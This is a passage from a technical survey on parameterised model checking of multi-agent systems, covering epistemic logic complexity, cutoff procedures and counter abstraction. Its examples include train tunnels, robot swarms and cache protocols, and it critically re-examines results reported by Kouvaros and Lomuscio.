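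Even without common knowledge, perfect recall requires a lot of computation. An algorithm must track the set of global states that an agent considers possible. At each step, it takes all successors of these states and keeps those that fit the agent's new observation. In the example, train 1's set goes from {WWG} to {WWG, WTR}, {TWR} and then {AWG}. The eight states of S(2) have 256 subsets. If we record the global state together with one such set for each train, there are up to 8 × 2¹⁶ = 524,288 combinations. S(3) has 20 global states, so there are up to 20 × 2⁶⁰ combinations, or about 2.3 × 10¹⁹.

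Checking statements about what one agent knows of another's knowledge requires sets of such combinations. *On the Complexity of Model Checking Knowledge and Time* gives exact memory bounds. Checking a formula that doesn't nest the knowledge of different agents, such as K₁¬K₁p, takes only polynomial memory. In the worst case, K₁K₂p takes exponential memory and K₁K₂K₁p doubly exponential memory, and each further change of agent adds another exponential.

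Some restrictions reduce the time or memory needed. Engelhardt and colleagues show that polynomial memory is enough, even with common knowledge, if agents communicate only by synchronous broadcasts to everyone. Cohen and Lomuscio, in *Non-elementary speed up for model checking synchronous perfect recall*, study formulas about knowledge and the past. The time needed grows polynomially with the size of the system for positive formulas, however deeply the knowledge operators are nested, but exponentially for negative ones. *Agent-Alternation-Free Epistemic Metric Temporal Logic with Past* (2026) adds time limits and operators for the past, and shows that exponential memory is enough if formulas don't nest the knowledge of different agents. By contrast, van der Meyden and Patra (2015), in *Undecidable Cases of Model Checking Probabilistic Temporal-Epistemic Logic*, find that adding probabilities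 can make the problem undecidable again.

These results all concern a single finite system. For agents with no controller, part of the earlier cutoff argument still works with asynchronous perfect recall. Deleting the surplus agents, or adding copies of agent 1, doesn't change the order in which agents 1 and 2 go through their states. Agent 1 can therefore rule out the same local states of agent 2 in S(2) and in S(n). With a clock, the argument fails because agent 1 would count the extra steps the copies take.

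### Muddy children of any number

Stan and Lin take a different approach, which handles negated knowledge and allows "some agent knows" anywhere in a formula. They write each global state as a word with one letter per agent. In the muddy children puzzle, m stands for a muddy child and c for a clean one, so cmm is a state with one clean child and two muddy ones. A finite automaton reads two words side by side, together with a mark at one child's position, and accepts if the words differ at most at the mark. This one automaton describes which states each child can distinguish, for any number of children.

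The father announces that at least one child is muddy, then repeatedly asks whether any child knows they are muddy. Each announcement removes the words that contradict it. For three children, the following words remain.

| Announcement | Words that remain |
|---|---|
| None yet | All eight |
| At least one child is muddy | All except ccc |
| Nobody knows that they are muddy | cmm, mcm, mmc, mmm |
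| Still nobody knows | mmm |

If the true state is cmm, "nobody knows" can be truthfully announced only once. After that, the second child can rule out ccm and so knows that they are muddy. In general, a word is removed once some child in that situation finds out whether they are muddy. The question is therefore whether repeating the announcement eventually removes every word.

Stan and Lin prove that, for a fixed number of announcements, an algorithm can compute a finite automaton that accepts exactly the states where the formula holds. This decides the formula for all sizes at once, although the worst-case complexity is again non-elementary. But the puzzle needs as many rounds as there are muddy children, so the language must allow an announcement to be repeated any number of times.

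Allowing repeated announcements makes the problem undecidable. The positions of three marks in a word can encode the program line and the two counters of a two-counter machine. Repeatedly announcing "this configuration has a next one" removes the halting configurations, then the ones a step before them, and so on. In long enough words, this removes the starting configuration if and only if the machine halts.

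Stan and Lin therefore look for a *disappearance relation*, which holds between two words of the same length when the first disappears no later than the second. If a finite automaton can compute this relation, the formula becomes decidable. To find such an automaton, they use Angluin's L*, a learning algorithm that proposes an automaton, tests it and corrects it with counterexamples. Each counterexample concerns words of a single length. There are finitely many such words, so a computer can work out which of them disappears first. The procedure terminates exactly when some finite automaton computes the relation.

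For the muddy children, a word with fewer muddy children disappears earlier. An automaton comparing two words therefore has to track the difference in the number of m's read so far. If at most nine children are muddy, this difference lies between −9 and 9, but without such a limit it can be any whole number, and the learning algorithm never terminates. Because the children are interchangeable, Stan and Lin can solve this by keeping only words with all the clean children first, such as ccmm, and adapting the announcement accordingly. An automaton can then compare two words by checking in which one the m's begin first.

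| Limit on the number of muddy children | Result |
|---|---|
| At most 3 | 3 seconds |
| At most 9 | 24 seconds |
| At most 10 | No answer within 5 minutes |
| At most 11 | Out of memory |
| No limit, with sorted words | 2.5 seconds |

The total number of children is unlimited in every row. The tool also took 36 seconds to verify a solution to a card puzzle with an open number of cards. Alice must make a public announcement that tells Bob who holds each card, while Cathy must not learn who holds any card except her own. The requirement on Cathy is a case of negated knowledge. However, only public announcements change what agents know in Stan and Lin's systems, so the method doesn't yet cover agents that also act, such as the trains.

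## Synchronous agents that see which actions occur but not how many

The voters in the last section all acted at once, and each saw which votes occurred but not who cast them or how many there were. Kouvaros calls such a system a *parameterised interpreted system*. At every step, each agent performs one of the actions its local state allows, and so does the environment. An agent's next state depends on its current state, its own action, the environment's action and the set of actions that the agents performed. The environment's next state also depends on this set. Nineteen yes votes and one no therefore look the same as one yes and nineteen noes, because both give the set {yes, no}.

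### Extra agents can hide by copying

These systems have two of the three features that let us simulate a counter machine: a controller and a zero test. If agents in state A must perform an action that no other agent performs, then A is empty whenever that action is missing from the set of observed actions. The systems lack the third feature, a step that moves exactly one agent. The controller can let agents in the reserve move to A, but any number of them may do so, and the set of actions is the same whether one agent moves or fifty do.

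If we add an agent to any path of S(n) and it copies agent 1 at every step, the set of actions at each step stays the same, so the other agents go through the same states as before. Everything that can happen in S(n) can therefore also happen in S(n + 1). We call a formula *universal* if it doesn't use E and has "not" only before basic facts; it may use X. If a universal formula fails at some size, it fails at every larger size.

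Emerson and Namjoshi proved this in *Automatic Verification of Parameterized Synchronous Systems* (1996) for a similar model, in which processes test one another's states instead of seeing one another's actions. They used the result to derive an algorithm for properties of single paths. They also found that the same model becomes undecidable if exactly one process moves at each step, because it then combines these single moves with the zero test.

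### Four steps to a cutoff

Kouvaros's procedure calculates a cutoff from the template and the formula. For example, suppose that stranded robots each have one flare. A robot is active (A) or done (D), and all of them start active. At each step, an active robot either fires its flare and is done, or holds it. A robot that holds stays active if it sees a flare at that step, and otherwise is done. Robots that are done do nothing.

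The formula AF Dᵢ means that robot i is eventually done. It holds for any number of robots, because robot i can stay active only while some other robot fires at every step, and each robot has only one flare.

The procedure first builds an abstract model that keeps the exact state of every agent the formula mentions, here robot 1, and records only which states the other agents occupy. This is counter abstraction with each count capped at one, so a count of one means "one or more". For example, A{AD} means that robot 1 is active and that the others include both active and done robots. The model has six states. The table shows what happens when robot 1 holds its flare.

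| What the other active robots do | From A{A} | From A{AD} |
|---|---|---|
| All fire | A{D} | A{D} |
| Some fire and some hold | A{AD} | A{AD} |
| All hold | D{D} | D{D} |

From A{D}, robot 1 is the last active robot, and the next state is D{D} whatever it does.

Every path of every instance with at least two robots has a counterpart in this model, so a universal formula that is true of the model is true of all those instances. The converse fails because the model also contains a spurious path, which no instance can follow. This path repeats the loop from A{AD} to itself in the middle row for ever, so robot 1 stays active and AF D₁ is false. Each time round, at least one robot fires and at least one holds. A hundred robots can do this up to 97 times after the first step, but no finite number can do it for ever. The model allows the endless loop because its count is capped at "one or more",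 and subtracting one from "one or more" can still give "one or more".

We can't just delete the loop, because real systems do go round it a few times. The second step is therefore to work out which repetitions matter, and this depends on the formula. AXXXXX Dᵢ, with five X's, means that robot i is done after five steps. This is true for up to five robots and false for six or more, so five repetitions matter for this formula. The *temporal depth* of a formula is the number of temporal operators nested inside one another, which is 5 for AXXXXX Dᵢ and 1 for AF Dᵢ.

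In the third step, the procedure unfolds the abstract model into a tree of paths and cuts each path before it repeats a loop more than d + 1 times in a row, where d is the temporal depth of the formula. Kouvaros argues that a formula of depth d can't distinguish between numbers of repetitions above d. The formula AF Dᵢ has depth 1, so a path may go round a loop at most twice in a row.

Finally, we count the agents needed to reproduce the whole pruned tree. The most demanding path is

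A{A} → A{AD} → A{AD} → A{AD} → D{AD} → D{AD} → D{AD} → D{D}.

At each of the first six steps, at least one of the other robots may have to fire while another stays active. This takes six robots that fire, one that stays active, and robot 1, so the cutoff is 8. For a formula of depth d about one robot, the same count gives a cutoff of 2d + 6.

The original procedure checks every size up to the cutoff, but for universal formulas it is enough to check the largest system, because a formula that fails in a smaller system also fails in larger ones. Here S(8) satisfies AF Dᵢ, so the formula holds for every number of robots.

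Kouvaros also applies the procedure to a synchronous version of the robots on tracks, checking whether a halted robot knows that any other robot will have halted two steps later. The formula for this property is about two robots and has depth 3. Sixteen more robots are enough to reproduce the pruned tree, so the cutoff is 18, and the formula holds.

### When the pruning never ends

The procedure is complete only if the pruned tree is always finite. The tree can be infinite when a path can switch between loops, although Kouvaros states that it is always finite. Suppose the flares are red or green, and each active robot remembers the colour it last saw (red, if it saw both). A sequence of flares can start with red and grow by repeatedly appending a copy of itself with the colours swapped, which gives red, green, green, red, green, red, red, green and so on. Axel Thue showed that no block of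 colours ever occurs three times in a row in this sequence, so the pruning for a formula of depth 1 never cuts the path that follows it. Each step uses up a robot, so no finite number of robots can follow the whole path, and the search for a cutoff never ends.

For universal formulas the problem is still decidable, because Emerson and Namjoshi have an exact test for spurious loops. The test uses a graph that has, for each step of a loop, an arrow from every occupied local state to each state that its agents move to, with the end of the loop joined to its beginning. A finite system can repeat the loop forever if and only if every arrow lies on a cycle in this graph. In the flare example, an arrow leads from A to D and none leads back, so A must eventually run out of robots, whatever the colours.

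A large enough system can follow any finite path of the abstract model, so finite paths need no test. One can therefore check a universal formula on the abstract model directly and accept an infinite counterexample only if it ends in a loop that passes the test. Refuting a formula with nested operators or knowledge operators may require several paths at once, but adding agents never removes any of them, so some large enough system can follow them all.

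Emerson and Namjoshi proved that their problem is PSPACE-complete, which means that it can be solved with polynomial memory and is as hard as any other problem that can. The running time can still grow exponentially with the number of template states. With ten template states, a five-state controller and one named agent, the abstract model has up to 10 × 1,023 × 5 = 51,150 states. Each additional named agent multiplies this limit by ten, while the number of unnamed agents has no effect. Safety properties are easier to check because a finite path can refute them, so the loop test is unnecessary.

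Emerson and Namjoshi used this shortcut to verify a draft standard for the single-wire bus that connects microcontrollers in a car. Several controllers may start sending at once, and the one with the most urgent message should get to finish. The template had about 50 states, and the bus combined with the property had about 400 states. A 1990s workstation took less than a minute to prove, for any number of controllers, that a less urgent message never prevails over a more urgent one.

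### Properties that appear only in large groups

A designer may not mind if a swarm of three robots fails, as long as every swarm of thirty or more succeeds. Kouvaros and Lomuscio, in *Verifying Emergent Properties of Swarms* (2015), call a number t an *emergence threshold* for a formula if the formula holds in every system with t or more agents. A formula that has such a threshold is an emergent property. Unlike a cutoff, the threshold gives no information about whether the formula holds in smaller systems.

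The new notion adds nothing for universal formulas. If such a formula fails for three robots, it fails for thirty, because the 27 extra robots can copy robot 1. So in this model, adding robots can never create a guarantee that something will happen on every path. This is a serious limitation for a theory of swarms, since people often hope that a large group of robots will reliably flock together even when a small group would not.

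An emergent property can be a possibility or a lack of knowledge. In the flare example, the property that a robot may still be active after five steps has an emergence threshold of 6. The property that no voter who sees a mixed result knows another voter's vote has a threshold of 3.

Kouvaros and Lomuscio present their procedure as sound and complete for all formulas about time and knowledge, including those that use E and "not" freely. No procedure can be, because such a formula can supply the feature that the system lacks. Suppose the controller runs a two-counter machine. To add 1 to counter A, it lets agents move from the reserve into a transit state, and stops for good if none does. While agents are in transit, the controller can either continue the program or run a test that ends the run. In the test, each agent in transit performs *left* or *right*, and if both actions occur, the controller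 enters a state called Two. So EX Two is true exactly when at least two agents are in transit. Subtraction works in the same way. The formula

E(¬(EX Two) U Halt)

then says that some path reaches the program's last line without ever moving more than one agent at a time. If the machine halts, this is true in every large enough system, and otherwise it is true in none. An algorithm that could always find an emergence threshold, or establish that there is none, would therefore solve the halting problem. The formula has a temporal depth of only 2 and doesn't mention knowledge. It isn't universal, so it doesn't affect the positive result above.

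Guarantees about probabilities can emerge. In *Verifying Emergence of Bounded Time Properties in Probabilistic Swarm Systems* (2018), Lomuscio and Pirovano consider properties with a time limit and let each agent choose its action at random, with fixed probabilities for each state. In a large swarm, every action that could occur at a given step almost certainly does, so their abstract model assumes that it does. If the property's probability in that model is above the required level, the property is emergent, and if it is below, the property is not. If the two are equal, checking the smallest system determines whether the property is emergent.

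For example, suppose each active robot tosses a coin to decide whether to fire. Robot 1 is still active after two steps if it doesn't fire in either step and at least one other robot fires in each. The abstract model gives this a probability of 1/4. With six robots the actual probability is about 0.18, and with seven it is just over 0.20. The property that this probability is at least 0.2 therefore has an emergence threshold of 7.

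### A swarm that fails to gather

Kouvaros and Lomuscio's main example is the Beta algorithm, published by J. Nembrini in 2005, which is meant to keep a swarm of robots together. In their simplified version, robots move on a grid of 5 × 5 cells whose opposite edges are joined, and each can detect robots at most one cell away, including diagonally. At each step a robot follows these rules:

- If it has lost contact with a robot that none of its present neighbours can detect either, it turns round.
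- Otherwise, if it has more neighbours than before, it turns left or right at random.
- Otherwise, it goes straight on.

All robots start in the middle cell, facing in any direction. Two robots are connected if a chain of neighbours links them. The formula is

for all distinct i and j: Kᵢ AF AG Cᵢⱼ,

where Cᵢⱼ means that i and j are connected. Every robot should know that it will eventually be connected to every other robot for good.

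In the model, robots act by reporting cells. In each round, every robot reports its own cell, then the occupied cells around it, and then moves. Kouvaros and Lomuscio calculate a threshold of 16 for either the formula or its negation, so checking 16 robots decides which of the two emerges. They state that a model checker would find the formula false, and conclude that the robots don't gather in a stable cluster. They give no running times and leave the implementation to future work. MCMAS-P, the tool described in Kouvaros's thesis, covers only asynchronous systems.

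Two robots are enough to refute the formula, so the verdict doesn't depend on the number 16. Suppose the two leave the middle cell in opposite directions. They are then two cells apart and out of contact, so both turn round and meet in the middle again. The model counts occupied cells, including a robot's own, so each robot counts one cell both before and during the meeting, and neither makes a random turn. They go straight past each other, lose contact again, and repeat this forever. In a larger swarm, the other robots can copy one of these two, so the formula fails for any swarm of two or more robots.

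This reasoning relies on a difference between the algorithm and the model. The algorithm uses the number of neighbouring robots, but the model can count only occupied cells, so ten robots in one cell count as one. With real counts, the two robots would each make a random turn when they meet. They might still choose opposite directions every time, so the formula would still fail for two robots. But extra robots could no longer copy them without changing the counts, so the result for larger swarms would need a new argument.

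### Which protocols fit

The model suits protocols in which one signal has the same effect as many. On the car's wire, the result is the same whether one controller or five send the dominant signal. Other examples are an alarm that anyone can raise, a vote that a single objection blocks, and a group that waits until nobody reports being unfinished. Agents can do nothing in a step, since a template can include an action for waiting.

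Protocols that must single out one of several identical agents can't be modelled this way. Emerson and Namjoshi point out that their model can't express mutual exclusion, even with a controller. If one train can enter the tunnel, a second can copy it and enter at the same moment. For the same reason, identical agents can't elect exactly one leader among themselves.

This model also can't express quorums or majorities of the whole swarm. In the Paxos protocol, for example, a group of computers settles on a value once a majority has accepted it, but you can't tell from the set of actions whether a majority has. The model can express a majority of a fixed committee of five, because the environment can include all five members in its own state, but no finite environment can hold the count for the whole swarm. Kouvaros and Lomuscio's *Formal Verification of Opinion Formation in Swarms* develops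 a separate abstract model for swarms whose members influence one another's opinions.

Some properties of a majority protocol can still be verified using a model that doesn't count votes. Whenever the votes are mixed, the model lets the environment choose the outcome. The model includes every behaviour of the real protocol, so any universal formula that holds in the model also holds in the real protocol, provided the agents keep the same local states. One can therefore prove that a unanimous proposal always passes, or that no agent acts before the result is known, but not that a proposal passes only if most agents voted for it, because in the model a single yes vote among a thousand may be enough.

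## Asynchronous agents and the three restricted classes

Systems that admit one agent at a time, such as the train tunnel, need Kouvaros's asynchronous model, the *parameterised interleaved interpreted system*. The trains in earlier sections were a simple case. The full model has five kinds of action and allows several templates, one for each *role* an agent can have.

| Kind of action | Who takes part | Example |
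|---|---|---|
| Asynchronous | One agent | A robot leaves its nest to look for food |
| Agent-environment | One agent and the environment | A train enters the tunnel and the light turns red |
| Role-synchronous | All agents of one role and the environment | All robots with access to a sensor halt |
| Global-synchronous | All agents and the environment | The tunnel passes from the priority trains to the ordinary ones |
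| Multi-role | One agent from each of two roles, and the environment | A robot notices a food source |

As before, any participant that isn't ready for an action blocks it. A multi-role action has a separate version for each pair of agents, so three robots and four food sources have twelve versions of "notice".

Agents can report to the environment one after another, so the environment can count them up to a fixed limit, which is impossible when it sees only the set of actions. A global action at the end of each round can synchronise the agents, so the asynchronous model can also describe systems that work in rounds.

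This flexibility makes the verification problem undecidable because, as Kouvaros argues, the model can simulate broadcast protocols, for which liveness is undecidable. To broadcast, an agent enters a sending state through an action it shares with the environment, and a global action then moves the sender and all the receivers. The earlier simulation of a two-counter machine needs only agent-environment and global actions, so even safety is undecidable here.

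### A procedure for the full model

Kouvaros's general procedure is sound but incomplete. As in the synchronous model, it starts with an abstract system that records only which states the unnamed agents of each role occupy. Since agents now move one at a time, each move of an unnamed agent has two versions, depending on whether any other agent remains in the state it left.

As before, if a formula of the usual language holds in the abstract system, it holds in every instance, but a failure in the abstract system may come from a spurious path. For example, the abstract system for the basic tunnel allows the following path, where trains 1 and 2 are named.

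| Action | Train 1 | Train 2 | States of the other trains | Light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | W | W | W | green |
| An unnamed train enters | W | W | W, T | red |
| An unnamed train exits, another stays behind | W | W | W, T, A | green |
| Train 1 enters | T | W | W, T, A | red |
| An unnamed train exits, none stays behind | T | W | W, A | green |
| Train 2 enters | T | T | W, A | red |

The abstract system goes wrong at the first exit. It doesn't record how many trains were in the tunnel, so it allows for one staying behind, even though the train that left was the only one there.

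If the formula fails in the abstract system, the procedure searches successively larger instances for one that can match whatever the named agents do there. Whenever a joint action occurs, any additional agent must also be able to get ready for it through moves that involve only itself and possibly the environment, and that return the environment to its previous state. The surplus agents in a larger instance can then get ready one after another without disturbing the rest. If S(c) meets these conditions, c is a cutoff, and Kouvaros checks all instances up to S(c).

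The search begins only if the abstract system violates the formula, and an instance S(c) meets the search's conditions only if it can match the abstract system's behaviour, including the violation. A successful search can therefore only lead to the answer "no", and the procedure can answer "yes" only in its first step. If a formula is true at every size but fails on a spurious path, no instance can meet the conditions, and the search never ends.

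Under the definitions Kouvaros gives, this happens with the tunnel. He states that an instance of the priority-train version with three trains of each kind meets the conditions. But the path in the table also exists in that version, with priority trains, and no real instance can match it.

The search may also run forever when the formula is false. In an earlier example, agents could reach H exactly when their number was even, so S(2) violates the formula that no agent reaches H. But an agent can't get ready for the joint step to H without changing the environment's record of how many have moved. So no instance passes the test on joint actions, and the procedure never checks S(2). Checking each instance as soon as the search gets to it would solve this problem. The procedure would then find every violation and fail to answer only for true formulas that the abstract system violates.

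### A robot that never catches up

Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2015), in *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Robot Swarms*, apply the general procedure to the Alpha algorithm, a simpler relative of the Beta algorithm. A robot is connected if it has at least α neighbours, and it follows these rules:

- In forward mode, it goes straight on while it is connected. When it loses the connection, it turns round and switches to coherence mode.
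- In coherence mode, it goes straight on until it is connected again. It then turns left or right at random and switches back to forward mode.

All robots start in the same cell and choose a direction. In each round, they move, report their cells one by one, and learn from the environment whether they are connected. The environment counts the robots in each cell up to α + 1, so two robots in one cell no longer count as one. Kouvaros checks whether every robot knows that it will be connected infinitely often, using a 5 × 5 grid with joined edges, a range of one cell, and α = 2. The abstract system violates the formula, and the search stops at three robots with the verdict that the algorithm fails.

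A lone robot never has a neighbour, so the property already fails in S(1). The verdict also establishes that adding robots doesn't help, and a simple run confirms this. One robot goes west and all the others go east. After one move, it is two cells from the others and out of range. It then turns round and follows them at the same speed, so it never catches up, while the others stay connected and keep going straight.

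Kouvaros describes this run for three robots. The two going east each have only one neighbour, so the threshold of 2 would have to count the robot itself. If it doesn't, the run still works for every swarm of four or more robots.

### Controllers that work like a lock

The general procedure fails on the tunnel because its abstract system does not record how many trains are inside. A different argument succeeds because the controller works like a lock. Once a train has entered, no other train can interact with the controller until that train leaves, which returns the controller to the state it was in before the train entered.

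To recognise such controllers, Kouvaros pairs one agent with the environment. Whenever the agent is ready for an action it shares with the environment, the environment must permit that action. He calls this an *agent-environment simulation*. For a single template, a model checker can test it on S(1), using one formula for each shared action *a*:

AG(the agent is ready for *a* → the environment permits *a*).

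With several roles, each template must pass the test with the environment separately. In the basic tunnel, S(1) has the states WG, TR and AG. In WG, the light is green and the train is ready to enter. In TR, the light is red and the train is ready to exit. In AG, the train isn't ready for any shared action. The tunnel therefore passes the test.

The environment must also permit each shared action in only one of its states. Suppose train 3 has passed through the tunnel while train 1 was waiting, and train 1 now enters. By the test, the controller already permitted train 1 to enter before train 3 came. It permits *enter* in only one state, so it must be in the same state now as it was then. We can therefore delete train 3's visit from the path without affecting train 1.

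Kouvaros says that the one-state condition doesn't limit which systems we can model, because we can give an action a different name in each state where the environment permits it. The new system is equivalent to the old one, but it may fail the test. For example, a controller that tracks whether an even or odd number of trains have passed needs two green states, so *enter* becomes *enter-even* and *enter-odd*. A waiting train is ready for both actions, but the controller permits only one of them at a time. Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2014) say in *Cutoff Techniques in the Verification of Open Multi-Agent Systems* that their cutoff relies on the one-state condition, which they can relax if there are no agent-environment actions.

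Without the agent-environment simulation, there may be no cutoff that works for all formulas with two variables. In an example by Kouvaros and Lomuscio, the environment alternates between two actions. The first sends an agent to a dead end, and the second lets an agent go once round a loop, so each trip round the loop uses up another agent. The formula "if agent i goes round c − 1 times, agent j never does" is true with c agents, because all the agents except i must end up in the dead end, which allows exactly c − 1 trips, and i makes them all. With c + 1 agents it is false, because there is one more trip, which j can make before going to the dead end itself. So for every c, some formula with two variables is true in S(c) and false in S(c + 1). This system fails the simulation test because an agent at the start is ready for both actions and the environment permits only one.

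### SGS: one agent at a time, or everyone

Kouvaros defines three classes of system by the actions they allow. *SGS* systems have asynchronous, agent-environment and global-synchronous actions. If an SGS system passes the test, the cutoff for each role is the number of variables the formula has for that role, or 1 if it has none. A model checker then only has to check the one instance with that many agents in each role.

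The proof deletes the surplus agents from a path of a large system. The small system stays in the same state wherever a surplus agent acted. The argument about train 3 shows that the environment is in the right state whenever a named agent needs it. The named agents go through the same local states in both systems, not just states with the same labels, so the result also holds for formulas about knowledge.

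Kouvaros and Lomuscio's 2013 paper, which covers only one template, gives a cutoff of at least 2 even for formulas about a single agent. It must be this high for all instances from the cutoff on to agree. Suppose the light turns red when an agent enters, and the only action possible on red is *finish*, a global action that requires every agent to be inside. This system passes the test. A single agent can enter and finish, but with two or more agents, only one can enter, so *finish* is never possible. The formula "no agent ever finishes" is therefore false in S(1) and true in every larger instance. Checking S(1) still gives the right answer on whether the formula holds for all sizes, since one failure is enough to show that it doesn't.

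The tunnel with priority and ordinary trains belongs to SGS, and both kinds of train pass the test. The property to verify is that a train in the tunnel knows that no other train of either kind is there. The formula for this property needs two variables for each role, so the cutoff is (2, 2), meaning two priority trains and two ordinary ones. The formula holds for a system of this size, so it also holds for any larger number of trains of each kind.

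### SMR: agents that depend on another role

*SMR* systems have asynchronous, agent-environment and multi-role actions, but no action that all agents of a role must perform together. In each multi-role action, one of the two agents must stay in its current state. This agent only has to be in the right state for the other to move, so the action resembles a disjunctive guard.

An SMR system must pass the same test, but its cutoff is larger because deleting surplus agents could remove one that a named agent depends on. For each role, Kouvaros adds the number of template states in which an agent can enable another agent's move to the number of variables. The small system can then keep one agent in each of these states that is reachable, while the named agents follow the path of the large system.

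In the example, a group of robots searches for food. A robot leaves its nest, wanders, notices a food source and moves towards it. If it reaches the source, the source changes from "not found" to "found", and the robot takes food home. If it fails, it looks for a source nearby and goes home if it finds none. There is no separate environment, so the test has nothing to rule out. Other agents depend on one robot state, "moving to food", and on both states of a source. The formula means that once a source has been found, every robot knows it. The formula has one variable for each role, so the cutoff is 1 + 1 = 2 robots and 1 + 2 = 3 sources.

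Kouvaros's procedure checks all six instances from (1, 1) to (2, 3), but checking the largest, (2, 3), is enough. The extra agents can stay in their initial states without blocking anyone, so a violation in a smaller instance also occurs in the largest.

He reports that the formula is true, but with the templates as he describes them, it is false even for one robot and one source. The robot is in the state "moving to food" both just before and just after it reaches the source, so it can't tell from its local state whether the source has been found. The number of states doesn't match the templates either. Two robots with four states each and three sources with two states each have at most 4² × 2³ = 128 global states, but the experiment had 648. The model in the experiment must have been more detailed than the printed one.

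### SFE: the environment joins in only when a whole role does

In *SFE* systems, an agent can act alone, with all the others of its role, or with all agents. The environment takes part only in the joint actions. This class extends the earlier one without a controller, and the same proof works. When agent 1 acts alone, the environment isn't involved, so it can't prevent the surplus agents from copying the action.

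The cutoff for each role is again the number of variables, or 1 if there are none. The system doesn't have to pass any test, so the procedure always gives an answer. Of the three classes, Kouvaros proves the verification problem decidable only for SFE.

The example is a variant of the earlier robots on tracks, with two types of robot that advance together. Robots of the first type share one sensor and halt together, and a global signal then halts the robots of the second type, which have no sensor. The formula expresses that a halted robot knows it is in the goal region. It has one variable for each type, so checking the system with one robot of each type is enough to prove the formula for any number of robots.

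The table compares the three classes, where m is the number of variables for the role in question.

| | SMR | SGS | SFE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions besides asynchronous ones | Agent-environment, multi-role | Agent-environment, global | Role-synchronous, global |
| Agent-environment simulation required | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cutoff for each role | m plus the number of states that other roles depend on, at least 1 | m, at least 1 | m, at least 1 |
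| Procedure sound | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Procedure complete | No | No | Yes |
| Instances Kouvaros checks | All from the number of variables up to the cutoff | One | One |

The SFE proof fails for the other two classes because an agent's move can change the environment so that a surplus agent can no longer copy the move. For example, a second train can't follow the first into the tunnel. When the test fails as well, Kouvaros gives no formula for the cutoff. The general procedure may still find a cutoff, as it did for the Alpha algorithm, which uses only the actions that SGS allows. But the procedure may also run forever.

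No better method could close this gap completely for SGS, because the actions that SGS allows are enough to simulate a two-counter machine. This construction fails the agent-environment simulation test, as it must. An agent in the reserve is ready to go to either A or B, but each line of the program permits only certain moves. The test therefore excludes environments that could use the agents as counters.

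SMR systems are different because they have no zero test, meaning that no action requires a state to be empty. Each action also involves at most two agents and the environment, so we can write the system as a Petri net. The methods for agents that meet in pairs can then decide safety properties, and liveness properties that concern single paths of the named agents. They work even for systems that fail Kouvaros's test, so these properties are decidable for SMR even though his procedure is incomplete.

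SFE achieves completeness by excluding every system in which a single agent interacts with the environment, so it can't express even the basic tunnel, where a train that enters has to turn the light red by itself.

### MCMAS-P

Kouvaros implemented these procedures in MCMAS-P. The user describes the templates, the environment and the formula, and labels each action with its kind. The tool uses the SFE procedure if the actions allow it. For SGS and SMR systems, it runs the test with one agent. It uses the general procedure for systems that fail the test or belong to none of the classes. MCMAS then checks the instances.

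Besides the robots and trains, Kouvaros verified MSI, MESI and MOESI, three protocols that keep the caches of a multiprocessor consistent and are named after the states a cached copy can be in. The formula means that if one cache has modified its copy of some data, it knows that any other cache's copy is invalid. Such protocols are difficult to model in a way that passes the agent-environment test, so these examples required the general procedure.

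| System | Procedure | Cutoff | Reachable states | Total time | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tunnel with priority trains | SGS | (2, 2) | 64 | 0 s | True |
| Robots searching for food | SMR | (2, 3) | 648 | 0 s | True |
| Robots on a track | SFE | (2, 2) | 15 | 0 s | True |
| Alpha algorithm | General | 3 | 177,243 | 532 s | False |
| MSI | General | not needed | 108 | 1 s | True |
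| MESI | General | not needed | 173 | 2 s | True |
| MOESI | General | not needed | 216 | 6 s | True |

The three cache protocols satisfy the formula in the abstract system, so they needed no search for a cutoff, and the table gives the abstract system's size. For the Alpha algorithm, that search took 507 of the 532 seconds. Kouvaros explains that the abstract system grows exponentially with the number of variables in the templates. The procedures for the three classes avoid building it.

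The cutoff listed in the experiment for the robots on the track is (2, 2), although (1, 1) is enough for the formula. The difference doesn't affect the number of states, because robots of the same type do everything together and so are always in the same state as each other.

For comparison, Kouvaros gives the times mentioned earlier for ordinary MCMAS on tunnels of a fixed size. It gave no answer for eighty trains within an hour, though its memory use rose only from about 10 megabytes with twenty trains to about 60 with sixty. He says these tunnels have equal numbers of priority and ordinary trains, but the state counts he lists for forty and sixty trains exactly match those of the basic tunnel. Kouvaros and Lomuscio had already reported in 2013 that their tool took under 0.1 seconds to run the test on the basic tunnel and check the cutoff instance, which has two trains and eight states.

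All these templates have finitely many states. *Parameterised Verification of Infinite State Multi-Agent Systems via Predicate Abstraction* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2017) extends the approach to agents whose variables can take infinitely many values. Predicate abstraction replaces the values with a finite number of true-or-false facts about them, such as whether a speed is above a limit. Methods for an unknown number of agents then apply to the resulting finite templates. Kouvaros and Lomuscio tried this on a version of the tunnel whose variables have infinite domains.

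## Agents that join and leave, fail, or pursue goals against others

In the systems described so far, the number of agents is unknown but fixed during a run, and every agent follows its template. In practice, bidders join auctions late or drop out, and robots break down. The formulas used so far also can't express whether a few agents could force an outcome on all the others. Kouvaros, Lomuscio and their co-workers have extended the verification problem to cover each of these cases.

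### Agents that come and go

*Formal Verification of Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Kouvaros, Lomuscio and colleagues, 2019) studies systems that start with only the environment. At each step, a new agent joins in the template's initial state, an agent leaves from whatever state it is in, or the environment and all the agents present act at once. Each new agent gets a number that no agent has had before. A run may involve any finite number of agents, since each one has to be built.

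Formulas can express whether an agent is present. Basic facts about an absent agent are false, so "train j is not in the tunnel" is true if train j is absent. An absent agent knows nothing. A present agent knows a fact if the fact holds in every reachable state in which the agent is present and has the same local state. Those states may contain any number of other agents, so an agent in an open system doesn't know how many others there are.

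It is harder to guarantee that an agent reaches a goal when agents can leave the system. For example, one formula requires every drone present to know that it will eventually reach its position in a formation. A drone that doesn't start in position can't know this, because it may leave first. A designer could instead require that each drone eventually reaches its position or leaves.

### Counters that lose agents

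Each agent here sees the set of actions that the *others* perform, unlike in the closed synchronous model, so it can tell whether it is the only one performing a certain action. A template can therefore let an agent move only if no other agent attempts the same move. The closed model lacked this step, and because of it even safety would be undecidable for these templates if the number of agents stayed fixed.

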